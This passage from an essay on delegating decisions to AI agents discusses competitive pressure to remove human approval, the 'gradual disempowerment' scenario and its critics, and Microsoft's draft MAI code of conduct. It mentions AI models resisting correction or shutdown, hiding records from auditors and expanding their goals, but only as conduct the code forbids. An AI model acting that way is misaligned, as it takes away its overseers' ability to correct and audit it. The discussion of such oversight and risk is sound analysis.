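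Schrage's proposal is theoretical. A charter would have the same gaps as any instructions written in advance, and the escrow could easily become one more queue that a tired person wants to clear. The proposal would still help with decisions that people can foresee and care about enough to list.

People can't delegate authority they don't have, which limits delegation when a decision affects others. The novelist's choice affects few people besides herself. But a judge can't hand sentencing over to an agent, even one that would pass exactly the sentences she would have, because the public gave that power to her and not to a substitute she chose. Mitelut and colleagues would have an AI consider the agency of everyone its actions affect. They accept that this may be impossible to calculate, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical substitute.

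They also consider whether humanity might reasonably trade much of its control for a safer and more predictable life, and ask who could accept that trade on everyone's behalf. Individual decisions might lead to the same result without anyone agreeing to it. If one furniture maker hands his firm to an agent, his employees can look for a human manager elsewhere, but they can't if nearly every firm does the same.

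### Firms that leave people out

Competition could move decisions from people to agents even if most people opposed it. Suppose two firms each have half of a market. One lets agents decide everything and grows by 20% a year, while the other waits for people to approve decisions and grows by 10%. After 20 years, people still have the final say at the second firm, but it has only about 15% of the market.

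The growth rates are invented, but the pressure on firms to stop waiting for people is greatest when agents judge as well as people do, as in this thought experiment. A firm gains something by waiting if people judge better, but if agents judge equally well, the wait only delays it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this reasoning to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less need to consider what people want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary incentives could erode human influence this way to the point of existential catastrophe, even without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI.

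*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, arguing that such accounts assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because people who are losing jobs and influence can strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to buy. But they may not act in time, since each step might seem too small to resist.

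Keeping people involved may also reduce efficiency less than the example assumes. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports work by John Horton and Peyman Shahidi, who found that the most efficient approach was to group an agent's tasks together and have people contribute at the start and end. Renee Gosline found that well-placed friction improved results with little loss of efficiency. Schrage even expects organisations that use agents to develop people's judgement to have an advantage over those that only want speed. But these arguments depend on people adding something to the result, so they give little reason to keep people involved once agents judge as well as they do.

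A law can do more than a firm acting alone, because it also binds the firm's competitors. A Victorian mill owner who shortened the working day on his own risked losing business to mills that didn't. Britain's Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited the hours of women and young people in textile mills, including his rivals'. A law could similarly require a person to decide who loses a job or a home. Firms abroad could ignore it, which is one reason Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination as well as regulation. People could also sign off on a machine's decisions without judging them, unless the law gave them the time and information to disagree.

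AI companies face the same pressure. Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants ways to "preserve human agency" when AI could do most tasks, and hopes companies will voluntarily slow down until they share safety standards. But a company that slows down alone takes the same risk as the mill owner.

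### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its MAI family of models. The code's stated aim is that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI". Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that a model must fail at a task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. It must never resist correction or shutdown, or hide records of its actions from human auditors. Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and the model needs new authorisation to continue beyond it.

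According to IT-Online's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026), Microsoft's code bars models from expanding the goals people give them. Models and any agents they delegate work to must obey shutdown instructions. Users and businesses can't override the code's bans on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

These rules address all three limits on delegation. Shutdown lets people take back control, the records help them see what an agent has done, and the bans protect others from some of the worst harms. But the code doesn't require people to make many decisions themselves. The furniture maker could let an MAI model run his firm until an agreed date without choosing anything in the meantime. Microsoft's draft therefore protects people's authority much more than their authorship or self-formation.

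It also divides that authority unevenly. Microsoft's code comes first, then the policies of the business that deploys the model, then the preferences of the person using it. An employee working with an agent may have less say over its goals than her employer or Microsoft, even if she has to live with the results.

Hennis notes that Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft to train its models. It planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it to guide development from 2027. The code doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so a customer who finds that MAI models give up on too many tasks could switch to a less restricted model without leaving Microsoft.
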